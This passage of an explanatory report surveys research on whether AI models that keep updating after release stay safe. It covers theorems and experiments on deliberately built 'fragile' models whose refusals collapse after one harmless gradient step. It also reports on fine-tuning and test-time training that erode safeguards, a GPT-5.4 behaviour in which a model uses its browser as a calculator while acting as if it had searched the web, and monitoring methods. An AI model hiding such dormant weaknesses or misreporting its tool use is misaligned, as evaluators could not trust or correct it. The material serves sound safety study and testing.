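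There is also a mathematical reason not to draw too sharp a line between text and weights. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, analyse the blocks that make up most language models, in which an attention layer passes its output to an MLP layer. Suppose the attention layer's output for a word is *a*, and adding some earlier text changes it to *a* + *d*. The MLP layer multiplies this output by a matrix of weights, W. Leaving the text out and changing the weights by

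ΔW = (W*d*)*a*ᵀ / ‖*a*‖²

gives exactly the same result, because (W + ΔW)*a* = W*a* + W*d* = W(*a* + *d*). The computer never makes this change to the weights. It is another way of describing what the text does.

The equivalent weight change differs for each word and disappears when the text is removed. A frozen model reading a prompt is therefore comparable to a model whose updates reset, and evaluators can test both in the same way. It is comparable to a model with continual updates only if the system also saves text between conversations. *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that saved text can replace weight updates for most practical purposes. If that is right, saved text would cause some of the same evaluation problems, because a memory built up over months also depends on a history that no tester has seen.

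A model's behaviour can still change when its weights are frozen, but the change is easier to trace and undo. Everything the coding agent had learned was in its summaries, so an operator could delete them one at a time to find out which ones weakened its refusals. When the learning is stored in an adapter, the only reliable remedy is to remove the whole adapter.

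## Why tests of the original weights cannot certify the updated ones

In the earlier example of a step that helped the main task and weakened a safeguard, the harm depended on the gradient of the safety loss. A tester who only sends requests and reads the answers never sees that gradient. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Hair-Trigger Alignment* that even an unlimited number of requests cannot establish that a model will still behave well after a single update.

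The result concerns black-box testing, in which the tester sees only inputs and outputs. In white-box testing, the tester can also examine the model's weights, gradients and activations.

### Alignment before and after an update

Bakman and colleagues start from a set O of forbidden pairs. Each pair consists of an input x and an output y that the model must not give in reply, such as a request for bomb-making instructions and an answer that contains them. A model f with weights θ is aligned, for the purposes of the paper, if

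f(x; θ) ≠ y for every pair (x, y) in O

A refusal test before release checks this for a sample of the pairs. The definition does not include usefulness, so a model that refuses everything can be perfectly aligned under it.

The second definition adds a set of update data, V. One gradient step on V, with learning rate α, turns θ into the updated weights θ'. The model's alignment is robust to V if f(x; θ') ≠ y still holds for every pair in O, whatever the value of α. Setting α to zero leaves the weights unchanged, so a robustly aligned model must also be aligned before the update. This is a minimal requirement because it covers only one step, and a deployed system may take thousands.

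### Two models with the same answers and different gradients

Two models can compute exactly the same function and still react differently to the same training example. Take a model with two weights that multiplies its input by both:

f(x) = w₂ · w₁ · x

One copy has the weights (1, 1) and another has (10, 0.1). Both return their input unchanged, so no black-box test can distinguish them. Each copy then takes one gradient step on the input x = 1 with a target of 2, a loss of ½(f − y)² and a step size of 0.1. Both output 1, so the error f − y is −1. The gradient for each weight is the error times the other weight.

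| | Balanced copy | Unbalanced copy |
|---|---:|---:|
| Weights (w₁, w₂) before | (1, 1) | (10, 0.1) |
| Output before | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient | (−1, −1) | (−0.1, −10) |
| Weights after | (1.1, 1.1) | (10.01, 1.1) |
| Output after | 1.21 | 11.011 |

The balanced copy moves a little towards the target, and the unbalanced copy goes far past it. The unbalanced copy's small weight has a large gradient because the model multiplies it by the large one. The step raises the small weight from 0.1 to 1.1, and the large weight then magnifies that change tenfold. The copies now differ on other inputs too. For x = 3, the balanced copy returns 3.63 and the unbalanced copy returns 33.033.

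Someone who knows the update in advance can choose where the output lands. With weights c and 1/c, the output after the step is

1.01 + 0.1(c² + 1/c²)

so a copy with c ≈ 6.31 outputs 5. If 5 were a forbidden output, this copy would pass every test before the update and produce it straight afterwards.

Language models can also be rescaled in many places without changing their output. Most of them compare the words in a text by multiplying a "query" matrix by a "key" matrix, so doubling one and halving the other leaves every answer unchanged. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Trajectory*, proves that gradient descent and the other standard training methods don't keep the original and rescaled copies equivalent if both are trained with the same learning rate. In one experiment, rescaling pairs of matrices in a partly trained model with 124 million weights changed its loss on held-out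 text by less than 0.0001. After 5,000 more training steps, the rescaled model had a perplexity of 24.6, against 20.8 for an unaltered copy.

That experiment measured how well the model predicts text and did not test its safeguards, but it does show that a difference invisible in the outputs can matter in a real network. Some imbalance also arises unintentionally during ordinary training. In Pythia 410M, a small public model, Kim found that the query and key matrices had come to differ in size by a factor of up to about six in the deeper layers.

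### What the theorems prove

The first theorem has two parts, which hold for any non-empty O and V under mild conditions:

1. Alignment before an update does not imply alignment after it. In symbols, "aligned for O" ⇏ "aligned for O and robust to V".
2. No black-box evaluation, even with unlimited access, can certify that a model's alignment is robust to V.

The proof generalises the two-weight example. It starts with a robustly aligned model whose last two layers multiply their input by a matrix W₁ and then by a matrix W₂. For any invertible matrix A,

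W₂W₁ = (W₂A)(A⁻¹W₁)

so a copy with the layers A⁻¹W₁ and W₂A gives the same output for every input. (In the example, A is the number 0.1.) The gradients of the copy are different, though. Bakman and colleagues show that for any forbidden pair (x₀, τ) there is a choice of A for which one step on V makes the copy answer x₀ with τ. A black-box test gets identical answers from the robust model and the fragile copy, so it has to give both the same verdict.

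The conditions are easy to meet. The model must get something wrong on the update data, since otherwise the gradient is zero, and the update data must overlap with x₀ in the features that reach the last two layers. The formal proof covers only a simple kind of network, trained on squared error with all but the last two layers frozen. Kim's result makes it plausible that the problem extends to the networks people use, but it doesn't prove the same theorem for them.

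The second theorem concerns the amount of hidden misbehaviour, which Bakman and colleagues measure by counting the forbidden pairs that a model produces:

H(f) = number of pairs (x, y) in O for which f(x) = y

An aligned model has H = 0. Bakman and colleagues state in a short summary of the paper that a single update can raise H to as much as h − 1, where h is the number of units in the layer between W₁ and W₂. A layer of 4,096 units could therefore conceal up to 4,095 forbidden answers, provided the layer feeding it is also wide enough. Thousands of wordings of one request add as much to the count as thousands of separate dangers, so the count doesn't measure severity.

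How much the theorems mean for a deployed system depends on whether the update data or the model is chosen first. The proof takes the update data as given and then finds a copy that fails after being updated on them. It doesn't produce a single model that fails after every possible update. In test-time training, the update data are whatever users send after release, so anyone who wanted to plant such a weakness would have to guess them. Experiments are needed to show whether a weakness designed for one set of data is also triggered by others.

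The definition also requires robustness "whatever the step size", which is very hard to achieve. If 5 is forbidden in the two-weight example, even the balanced copy fails the definition, because a step of about 1.24 takes its output to 5. An operator who always used a step of 0.1 could reasonably ignore that failure. But the proof still applies to that operator because it fixes the step size before choosing A, so knowing the exact step size in advance doesn't make a black-box test any more informative.

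### One update on real language models

Proving that such a language model could exist does not show that anyone could build one. Bakman and colleagues built several, from Meta's Llama-3.2-3B and from Mistral-7B, and compared each with the ordinary version. The standard update was one gradient step, with a step size of 0.0001, on 32 harmless examples from Alpaca, a collection of general instructions and answers. They then repeated the test with other Alpaca examples, examples from Dolly, a similar collection, and school mathematics problems from GSM8K.

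The table gives results on AdvBench, a set of about 500 requests for harmful content. The score is the share of answers that a separate safety classifier rated as safe.

| Update | Ordinary Llama | Fragile Llama | Ordinary Mistral | Fragile Mistral |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0.975 | 0.954 | 0.852 | 0.948 |
| Standard Alpaca examples | 0.973 | 0.085 | 0.809 | 0.044 |
| Other Alpaca examples | 0.973 | 0.094 | 0.851 | 0.232 |
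| Dolly | 0.987 | 0.223 | 0.788 | 0.080 |
| Mathematics problems | 0.975 | 0.923 | 0.786 | 0.853 |

The ordinary Llama model barely changed. The ordinary Mistral model lost up to 6.6 percentage points, far less than the fragile versions lost but not negligible for a single step. Before any update, the fragile Mistral model scored almost ten points higher than the ordinary one, so a company choosing between them on this test would have picked the fragile one.

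The same thing happened with honesty and privacy. A fragile Llama model answered 54.9% of trivia questions correctly before the standard update and 6.2% afterwards. *LLM misalignment can be one gradient step away*, a blog post about the research, reports that the updated model said the Earth is a giant purple planet and that five apples minus two leaves seven. In the privacy test, models were supposed to withhold facts about invented authors. A fragile Llama model revealed none of them before the update and all of them afterwards. Its score on general questions about the world barely changed, from 0.933 to 0.927, so an operator who checked only whether the updated model was still useful would not have noticed the privacy failure.

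The mathematics problems mostly failed to trigger the weakness, which suggests that the update has to resemble the one the builder planned for. But when Bakman and colleagues built versions for a step ten times larger, the mathematics problems did trigger it. The fragile Llama model's average score on AdvBench rose from 1.03 to 4.85, on a scale from 1 (safe) to 5 (harmful). With a step ten times smaller than the standard one, they could not produce a model that passed the tests before the update and failed them afterwards. Small steps may therefore make such a weakness harder to hide, at least with their method, although a continually updating model takes many such steps.

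More training on harmless data did not repair the damage either. After 200 steps on the standard examples, the fragile Llama model still scored only 0.185 on AdvBench, and after 200 steps on other Alpaca examples it scored 0.317.

Bakman and colleagues also tested the prediction that more harmful answers can be hidden in models with more adjustable weights. They used random strings of tokens in place of harmful answers, and counted how many could be hidden in a Llama model before an update and appear after it. The number grew roughly in proportion to the size of the adapter they trained. They describe this as growth with model scale, but all the adapters belonged to the same 3-billion-weight model, so the experiment doesn't compare small models with large ones.

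### How far the result reaches

Bakman and colleagues deliberately built their models to be this fragile, and they do not claim that ordinary training does the same. The blog post calls natural occurrence "not likely", but it notes that milder losses after harmless fine-tuning are well documented (discussed in the next section). Gloaguen and colleagues had also independently built models whose harmful behaviour stayed dormant until someone fine-tuned them.

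The threat is therefore most realistic for a company that downloads a model from a source it doesn't fully trust and then lets it adapt. A developer that trained its own model has reason to think nobody planted a weakness, because it knows how the model was made. Black-box tests add nothing to that evidence. If one model in a thousand were fragile in this way, and fragile and robust models passed the tests equally often, one in a thousand of the models that passed would still be fragile.

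The copies in the proof match the original on every possible input, but the fragile language models in the experiments do not, so a thorough enough black-box test might find a difference before any update. Bakman and colleagues reply that a builder who knows the benchmark can make sure the model passes it. This is a good reason to distrust public benchmarks, but it applies much less to a test whose questions the builder has never seen. Even so, the fragile models did well on AdvBench without being trained on it.

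Bakman and colleagues include test-time training among the updates they are worried about, but the examples in their experiments were instructions paired with answers. They did not test whether a step on a user's message alone, which would have a different gradient, causes the same failures. The theorem does not distinguish between the two cases, since a self-supervised objective also supplies a target, such as the next word.

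### Inspecting the weights

In the two-weight example, a tester who can inspect the weights can distinguish the two copies even if black-box tests can't. Knowing the weights and the update example, the tester can use the small-step approximation, which multiplies gradients together, to predict that the unbalanced copy's output will rise by 10.001. The true rise is 10.011. In a large network the approximation is less accurate, and the tester still has to know which data the model will train on and which behaviour to check.

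An operator could also remove the imbalance before allowing any updates. Kim's method rescales each pair of matrices until both have the same overall size, which turns (10, 0.1) back into (1, 1) without changing any answer. In the 124-million-weight model, this brought the final perplexity to within 0.02 of the unaltered copy's. Rescaling takes little compute, but it is only a partial precaution, because the proof of the first theorem allows matrices A that mix the hidden units together, and equalising sizes does not undo that. Kim did not try the method on models with hidden harmful behaviour, and the fragile language models may be fragile for reasons other than imbalance.

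Another option is an update rule that is unaffected by such rescaling. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) describes several, starting with Path-SGD from 2015. Copies that differ only in scale would stay equivalent under these rules, but the same objection about more general matrices applies.

Gradient measurements can mislead. In *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026), Kim made two copies of a text classifier that gave identical predictions. A common method ranks a model's attention heads (the parts that compare words) by the size of their gradients and removes some of them. It removed different heads from the two copies, leaving one with 50.9% accuracy and the other with 94.8%. Kim concludes that such measurements aren't properties of the function a model has learned. This is a serious problem for using gradients to identify which parts of a model matter,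 but less of a problem for predicting an update, because the update also depends on the particular weights that implement the function.

Examining a model's activations without intervening can also miss safety weaknesses. Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026), in *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*, built altered versions of three small models that refused direct harmful requests at least as reliably as the originals. A probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations and separates refusals from harmful answers, had nearly identical scores on the altered and original models. Differences appeared only when the researchers trained the models further or changed their activations. When trained on harmful examples, the altered models complied with 80% of harmful requests within five steps, while the originals took between 10 and 25. A small, targeted change to the activations produced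 harmful answers to 54–86% of prompts in the altered models and 3–48% in the originals.

Jiang and colleagues trained on openly harmful data, so their test measures resistance to an attacker more than to everyday messages. They also tested four publicly released models with safety training. None showed a large hidden weakness, although one failed on 16 of 60 prompts under a targeted change, compared with 8 under a random one. Four models are too few to estimate how common such weaknesses are.

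Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Skin-Deep*, tried to predict fragility from activations alone, before any update. Their score summarises how a model internally separates harmful from harmless requests. Among five initially safe models, the one with the lowest score complied with 68% of harmful requests after fine-tuning on 200 harmless examples, while the other four complied with 100%. A score with no predictive value would pick out the right model one time in five. Because the other four tied, the experiment can't show whether the score ranks them correctly. Lee and colleagues do not present the score as a calibrated forecast.

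### Applying the update and testing again

The theorems do not apply to a tester who can examine the updated model. Evaluators who apply the update to a copy and repeat the refusal test would easily see a fall from 0.954 to 0.085, and they don't need access to the weights if someone else runs the update. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) argues that evaluations should routinely include changes to weights and activations. It reports that the success of some of these attacks correlates with the success of new input-only attacks, so the results can be informative even about models whose weights outsiders can't change. *TamperBench* (2026) provides common tools for such tests, covers both harmless and malicious fine-tuning, and measures refusals and general ability separately.

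Models that nobody designed to be fragile can also differ in this way. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) compares methods for removing hazardous knowledge and finds that models with about the same score on a test of that knowledge regain it at different speeds during the same further training.

This approach works only if the rehearsed update resembles the real one. An evaluator who had rehearsed only with mathematics problems would have measured a score of 0.923 for the fragile Llama model and approved it. The first batch of general instructions would then have lowered the score to 0.094 or 0.223, depending on the collection. This is less of a problem when updates reset after every input. When updates accumulate, the theorem applies again to each new set of weights, so passing a black-box test after update 10 does not certify the model for update 11.

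The blog post raises another possibility, which is to rely on filters outside the model instead of the model's own safeguards. A frozen filter keeps the weights that evaluators tested, however often the model changes. One commenter on the post objects that more capable models will be able to fool their filters more easily.

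## What ordinary updates have done to language models' safeguards

Most deployed models, unlike the fragile ones Bakman and colleagues built, have not been tampered with, and most of the data they would learn from was not chosen to cause harm. Much of the evidence about such updates comes from fine-tuning, in which a developer trains a finished model on more examples. These usually pair a question with an answer, whereas test-time training has only the user's text. Fine-tuning still shows what can happen to refusals when a model's weights change for an unrelated reason. Two papers from 2026 directly tested updates on data without answers.

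### Fine-tuning on harmless data

In 2023, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama 2 7B Chat on Alpaca and Dolly, the collections of general instructions that Bakman and colleagues later used. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) recounts that both models then gave more harmful answers. Newer models have the same weakness.

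Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion weights. For most versions, they trained an adapter for 200 steps on 1,600 examples from Alpaca, Dolly, Code-Alpaca (programming instructions), GSM8K (school mathematics problems) or MedQA (medical exam questions). They ran each setup with three random seeds. They then sent each version 288 harmful requests and used another AI model to judge whether it had complied.

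In 84 of the 138 versions, the share of harmful requests that the model answered rose by at least ten percentage points. For example, Llama 3.1 8B originally refused to explain how to rob a bank. It began to write a plan after training on Alpaca, but still refused after the same amount of training on mathematics problems.

The table shows the average share of harmful requests that the seven models in the main experiment answered. The middle column averages nine runs on Alpaca, Dolly and Code-Alpaca, and the last column averages six runs on GSM8K and MedQA.

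| Model | Before training | After general or coding instructions | After mathematics or medical questions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1% | 44% | 1% |
| Ministral 8B | 24% | 66% | 24% |
| Qwen3 8B | 3% | 27% | 3% |
| Qwen3 14B | 1% | 19% | 1% |
| Qwen3 32B | 2% | 17% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 7% | 16% | 4% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 1% | 23% | 14% |

The kind of data mattered. Alpaca raised harmful answers by at least ten points in all 21 of its runs on these models, Dolly in 18 and Code-Alpaca in 15. The mathematics and medical questions mostly had little effect, but OLMo answered between 24% and 36% of harmful requests after training on the mathematics problems. Fraser and colleagues also cite earlier work in which the same problems weakened the safeguards of Llama 2 7B. A developer can't assume that a dataset that was safe for one model will be safe for another.

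Larger models in the Qwen3 family kept more of their refusals, but going from 14 to 32 billion weights made little difference. Differences between families were bigger. Harmful answers rose by 43 points in the 8-billion-weight Llama model and by 24 points in the Qwen3 model of the same size.

Runs that differed only in their random seed also gave different results, typically about 5 percentage points apart and at most 26. After training on Code-Alpaca, Qwen3 14B answered 10% of harmful requests in one run and 36% in another. Fraser and colleagues found a similar spread in the smaller Llama 3.2 1B, which complied with 73% or 82% of unsafe requests depending on the seed. A developer who does only one trial run of an update might therefore underestimate how much it can weaken a model's safeguards.

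### Learning rate and other settings

Some of this damage is avoidable. Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, argue that poor training settings often cause it. They reduced unsafe responses from 16% to about 5% by choosing a better learning rate, batch size and number of steps.

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) are less optimistic. In *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, they develop a theory that limits how much ability a model can gain from fine-tuning without losing safety. The two positions are compatible if good settings prevent only the avoidable part of the safety loss.

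*DataRx* (2026) reports that a higher learning rate gave better accuracy on most of the tasks the models were being trained for, so a developer who picks the rate with the best task accuracy may do more harm to refusals. Mistral, which had the weakest safeguards of the models in that comparison, lost a lot of safety even at a low rate of 0.00002. *DataRx* suggests that earlier work may have underestimated the risk because it combined cautious learning rates with models that had stronger safeguards.

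Fraser and colleagues used the same low rate but trained for much longer. They trained Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B for five passes through 14,624 examples, or about 1,140 steps of 64 examples each. Both models became substantially more harmful, whether trained on Alpaca or Dolly. Further passes either increased the harm or left it at its new level. A low learning rate is therefore little guarantee of safety if the updates continue, although the experiment did not compare different rates.

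The number of weights that change may matter too. When Cao and colleagues trained all the weights of Llama 3.1 8B on general or coding instructions, it answered 53–84% of harmful requests, compared with 34–59% when they trained only an adapter. However, the two methods also used different learning rates, which may explain some of the difference.

### Models that still recognise harmful requests

A fine-tuned model might answer a harmful request because it no longer distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, or it might still distinguish them but refuse less often. A refusal test gives the same result in both cases.

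To tell them apart, Cao and colleagues trained probes on the activations of each original model to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. They then applied the same probes to the fine-tuned versions, both at the end of the user's request and at the last token before the model's answer. At the end of the request, the probes worked as well as before in all 138 versions, including a version of Ministral that complied with 92% of harmful requests.

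The change appeared just before the answer. In versions that had lost at least ten points, the gap between harmful and harmless requests there had shrunk to a median of 38% of its original size, compared with 87% in the others. The gap tended to be smaller in models whose refusals had weakened more.

The models therefore still carry the information that a request is harmful, but it seems to have less influence on how they begin their answers. Probes can't prove that its influence has fallen, because they show what information is present, not whether the model uses it. The probes were also less accurate on requests from sources they hadn't been trained on, and the gap at the end of the request shrank somewhat on those requests. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* supports the general idea with a different method, concluding that fine-tuning shifts safety behaviour to less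 influential parts of a model without erasing it. If so, it may be possible to restore refusals without reteaching the model what is harmful.

The answers in the training data may explain much of the damage, since the model learns directly from them how to begin a reply. Fraser and colleagues tested this by keeping the questions from Alpaca and Dolly and replacing the answers with ones Llama 3.2 1B wrote itself. Training the model on its own answers did far less harm, and after one pass through the Dolly questions it was slightly safer than before. The researchers conclude that most of the damage comes from the new content rather than from training itself.

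This is mildly encouraging for test-time training on users' messages, because they contain no answers for the model to imitate. But those messages are also new content, so only a direct test can show whether safeguards survive this training.

### Training on the request itself

Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) ran such a test in *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails*. In the simplest version, a model receives a harmful request in its ordinary wording and trains for one to ten gradient steps to predict the words of that request, never training on a harmful answer. It then answers with the updated weights, and the system restores the original ones.

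The researchers generated ten answers to each of 50 harmful requests. The table shows the share of requests that received at least one harmful answer when the updates changed only an adapter.

| Model | No update | 1 step | 2 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma 7B | 10% | 6% | 8% | 8% | 4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2% | 0% | 22% | 22% | 2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 4% | 4% | 6% | 4% | 8% |
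| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 8% | 26% | 12% | 10% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2% | 38% | 16% | 4% | 14% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0% | 16% | 4% | 2% | 2% |
| Qwen3 32B | 2% | 0% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| Average | 4% | 13% | 10% | 7% | 6% |

Antonelli and colleagues summarise this as a rise from 4% to 17%. The 17% figure uses each model's highest result, regardless of the number of steps. An operator would have to choose a number of steps in advance, and on these figures the average would then be between 6% and 13%. Each request counts for two percentage points, so many of the smaller differences in the table represent only one or two requests.

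Counting a request as harmful if any of ten answers is harmful also gives a higher rate than a person who asks once would experience. The share of individual answers that were harmful rose from about 1% to 8%, again using the worst number of steps for each model. The ten-answer measure is still reasonable for a public service, where people can ask repeatedly.

The two largest models hardly changed, but the researchers reused settings from smaller models and note that better-chosen ones might have a larger effect. Qwen3 32B also did worse on a second set of 48 requests, which asked for help with weapons and illegal drugs. It answered 10% of these before any update and 21–25% afterwards, regardless of the number of steps. Llama 3 70B never answered more than 2% of them.

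On Tinker, a commercial service that lets customers train adapters, neither Qwen3 8B nor the 120-billion-weight GPT-OSS answered any of the 50 main requests after five or ten training steps. The Qwen3 8B result roughly matches the table, where the effect had almost disappeared by five steps.

It is unclear why more steps often reduced the harm. Repeated training on a single short text may have damaged the models' ability to write coherently. Antonelli and colleagues counted an answer as harmful only if it was also coherent, so a model that produced gibberish would have looked safe. They required coherence because the automated judge otherwise misclassified broken text as real instructions, which overstated the share of harmful answers by up to 13 percentage points. The figures above already include this correction.

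Some of the same updates also made models more willing to answer harmless questions. Before any update, Llama 3 8B refused 30% of a set of harmless requests on sensitive topics. After two update steps, it refused 10%. A developer who measured only needless refusals would have seen an improvement, although the same number of steps raised the model's score on the main harmful set from 2% to 22%.

A test with the updates switched off would have missed the drop in refusals. Qwen2.5 7B answers 2% of the harmful requests before any update and 38% after one update step.

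### Training on harmless messages

In Antonelli and colleagues' experiment, the model learned from a harmful request. Most messages to a real service are harmless, so it matters whether learning from them also weakens refusals.

Feng and colleagues provide the best evidence on this in *Adaptation or Poisoning?*, using the session-persistent chat service described earlier. On each of four models with 4 to 8 billion weights, they ran 100 conversations of twelve messages, the last of which was a harmful request. In one condition the weights stayed frozen, and in the others the system could update its adapter after each of the first eleven messages. They then generated ten answers to each final request and checked whether any was harmful.

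With frozen weights, the four models gave at least one harmful answer in an average of about 44% of conversations. This rose to 66% when the models learned from the messages the researchers had written to lead up to the harmful request, so people who choose the inputs can steer the updates.

The more useful result for ordinary use came from changing only the text that the adapters trained on, while the models read and answered the same messages. The average was 43.5% both with harmless messages on the same topic and with unrelated harmless instructions from Alpaca. Updating on harmless text therefore added nothing on average, and most of the extra harm depended on what the models had learned from.

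Individual models changed in different directions. After learning from harmless messages on the same topic, Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer in 30% of conversations, up from 20%, while Gemma 4 fell from 19% to 14%. After the unrelated instructions, Gemma rose to 28% and Qwen2.5 7B fell from 69% to 58%. With 100 conversations per model, some of these changes could be due to chance. But a real effect in a particular model is also possible, and it would matter to an operator running only that model.

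This result is milder than Cao and colleagues' finding that Alpaca weakened every model they fine-tuned in the main experiment. Feng and colleagues' models trained for far less time, taking at most eleven steps on one message each, whereas Cao and colleagues' models took 200 steps on eight examples each. Even after 25 of those 200 steps, harmful answers had risen by a median of 9 points in the runs that ended with weaker refusals. Feng and colleagues also used Alpaca's instructions without the answers. Either difference could explain the milder result, and no experiment has yet separated them.

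The evidence so far suggests that a short session of learning from harmless messages does little damage to refusals in small models. It doesn't show that the same updates would be harmless if the system kept them after the session.

### Gaps in the evidence

The longest of these experiments, at 1,140 steps, was by Fraser and colleagues, and it covers far less training than a continually updating service might do in a few months. A service that received 100,000 messages a day and took one step for every 100 would pass 1,140 steps on the second day. Antonelli and colleagues stopped at ten steps, and Feng and colleagues at eleven.

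Extrapolating from the shorter runs is risky. In Cao and colleagues' runs that ended with weaker refusals, harmful answers had risen by a median of 9 points after 25 steps, 18 after 50, 20 after 100 and 22 after 200. The rise may have slowed because the researchers gradually lowered the learning rate during each run, as is usual in fine-tuning, which made the later steps smaller. A service that kept its learning rate constant might not see the same slowdown.

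*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviews 683 papers on agents whose weights, memories or tools change through experience. It reports that few of these papers test a system again after it has resumed learning, and it calls for evaluations that follow a system over time.

The models tested are also smaller than the strongest ones companies offer. Results from models with 70 and 120 billion weights are reassuring on the main set of requests, but Qwen3 32B's results on weapons and drugs show that resistance on one test may not carry over to another. Nobody has published a comparable test of a frontier model that updates on its users' messages.

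An update could change how a reasoning model works so much that its old refusal score is no longer a fair baseline. Cao and colleagues fine-tuned one such model, a version of Llama 8B that had learned to reason from DeepSeek's R1. Before training, it completed its reasoning for 249 of the 288 harmful requests. After training on general or coding instructions, it did almost no reasoning and answered directly. The researchers left it out of their main results because its outputs before and after training were too different in kind to compare.

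All these results concern a model's willingness to give harmful answers, not its ability to cause harm. Cao and colleagues counted partial attempts as compliance. Antonelli and colleagues' judge required specific details but did not establish whether they would work. Fraser and colleagues measured how toxic the answers to requests for hate speech were. After training on Dolly, Mistral's answers became more toxic, while Llama's changed much less even though Llama complied more often. So two models with similar refusal scores can differ in how toxic their answers are.

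A dangerous ability could also grow while refusals stay the same. Hu and colleagues' updates improved a model's answers about medicine and its results in mathematics, so learning from specialist messages could plausibly improve its knowledge of biology or hacking too. Evaluators could find out only by repeating their expert tests of dangerous abilities after the updates, which none of the experiments above did.

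The final gap in the evidence is the effect of ordinary traffic, which is mostly harmless but includes some harmful messages, in an order that no researcher has arranged. Feng and colleagues ran Qwen3 8B through 400 sessions of messages from real ChatGPT conversations with the updates switched on, but they used the sessions to check a detector for false alarms and did not report whether the model's refusals had weakened. A direct test would send the same harmful requests at the end of each session, once with the updated adapter and once without it.

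## Testing and monitoring a model while it changes

Before release, a developer can partly fill the gap in the evidence about ordinary traffic by running recorded conversations through the update rule in the order they arrived, then testing the resulting model. OpenAI has built much of what this requires, though for models that don't learn from live traffic. After release, the operator also needs a way to detect when updates have gone wrong, usually without correct answers to compare the model's outputs against.

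### Simulating a deployment

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tried to forecast how often a new OpenAI model would misbehave with real users. Their method reuses conversations that people had with the previous model:

1. Sample recent conversations at random and cut each one off after a user's message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
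3. Search the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Have another AI model grade the replies for known kinds of misbehaviour, and use the rate of each kind as the forecast.
5. After release, grade real replies in the same way and compare the results.

The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5-series models and tracked 20 categories, including harassment and deceiving the user about tools. In 13 cases, the real rate of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of them, while OpenAI's existing test, a set of real prompts that had caused trouble before, was right in 7. The simulation's predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones.

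For GPT-5.4, however, the forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2. The largest miss was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. The researchers also improved the simulation after GPT-5.4's release, though before they looked at the results.

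To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer samples of its own real conversations inside the simulation, so any remaining difference had to come from the simulated environment. The environment accounted for most of the largest errors, and without its effect the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. That is encouraging, because a company can fix its software more easily than it can predict what users will ask.

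The simulation also helps in testing models that behave differently when they detect a test. When asked to tell tests from real use, GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of transcripts from conventional evaluations. The rate for simulated conversations was much closer to the rate for real ones.

Outside evaluators could run a less accurate version with public data. When the researchers replaced OpenAI's private data with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44.

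### Adding the updates

Williams and colleagues generate one reply per conversation, and the order of the conversations doesn't matter because the tested model doesn't learn from them. A simulation of a model that updates would have to include its learning. How much this adds to the simulation depends on how long the updates last.

If updates reset after each input, the developer only has to switch them on before generating the reply. If they last for a session, the simulation has to update the model after each earlier message in the conversation. The recorded messages are then slightly unrealistic, because users wrote them in response to the old model's answers.

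Testing continual updates requires a longer replay of production data. The developer could apply the update rule to conversations from the first ten days of March, save the weights and test them on conversations from 11 March, then continue updating through 20 March and test again. The data has to stay in time order, as it does when testing malware detectors. At each test, the developer would also send the model a fixed set of harmful requests, because a random sample of ordinary traffic contains few such requests.

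One replay isn't enough, because results can vary widely with the random seed, as they did in Cao and colleagues' fine-tuning runs.

Testing several saved versions also leaves less data for each. Williams and colleagues used about 700,000 conversations to rule out new kinds of misbehaviour that occur in more than roughly 3 per 100,000 conversations, assuming their search finds anything that occurs at least ten times. If a developer split that many conversations evenly among ten versions, the limit for each would rise to about 29 per 100,000.

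Even a long replay of recorded traffic leaves out how people react to the changed model. If updates made a chatbot more willing to help with malware, word would spread and more people would ask for that help, but traffic recorded from a stricter model wouldn't include those extra requests.

### An alarm that needs no labels

Once the model is in use, Schirmer and colleagues propose a monitor for classifiers that adapt without labels. It tests the hypothesis that the model's average error since release has never exceeded its original error by more than an agreed tolerance:

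[R₁(p₁) + R₂(p₂) + … + R_t(p_t)] / t ≤ R₀(p₀) + ε, at every step t

Here p₀ is the original model and R₀(p₀) is its risk, or expected error, on data like that used before release. After the *k*th update the model is p_k, and R_k(p_k) is its risk on the data arriving at that step. The tolerance is ε. Each version is therefore assessed only on the data it handled, against a standard set by the original model.

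The monitor has to check this after every batch, so the risk of a false alarm accumulates. If each check had a 5% chance of a false alarm and the checks were independent, the chance of at least one in 100 checks would be 99.4%. Schirmer and colleagues avoid this with a confidence sequence, a series of bounds that all hold at once with a chosen probability, however often the operator checks. These bounds are wider than ordinary confidence intervals, so real problems take longer to detect. In their experiments, they allowed a 20% chance that the monitor would ever raise a false alarm.

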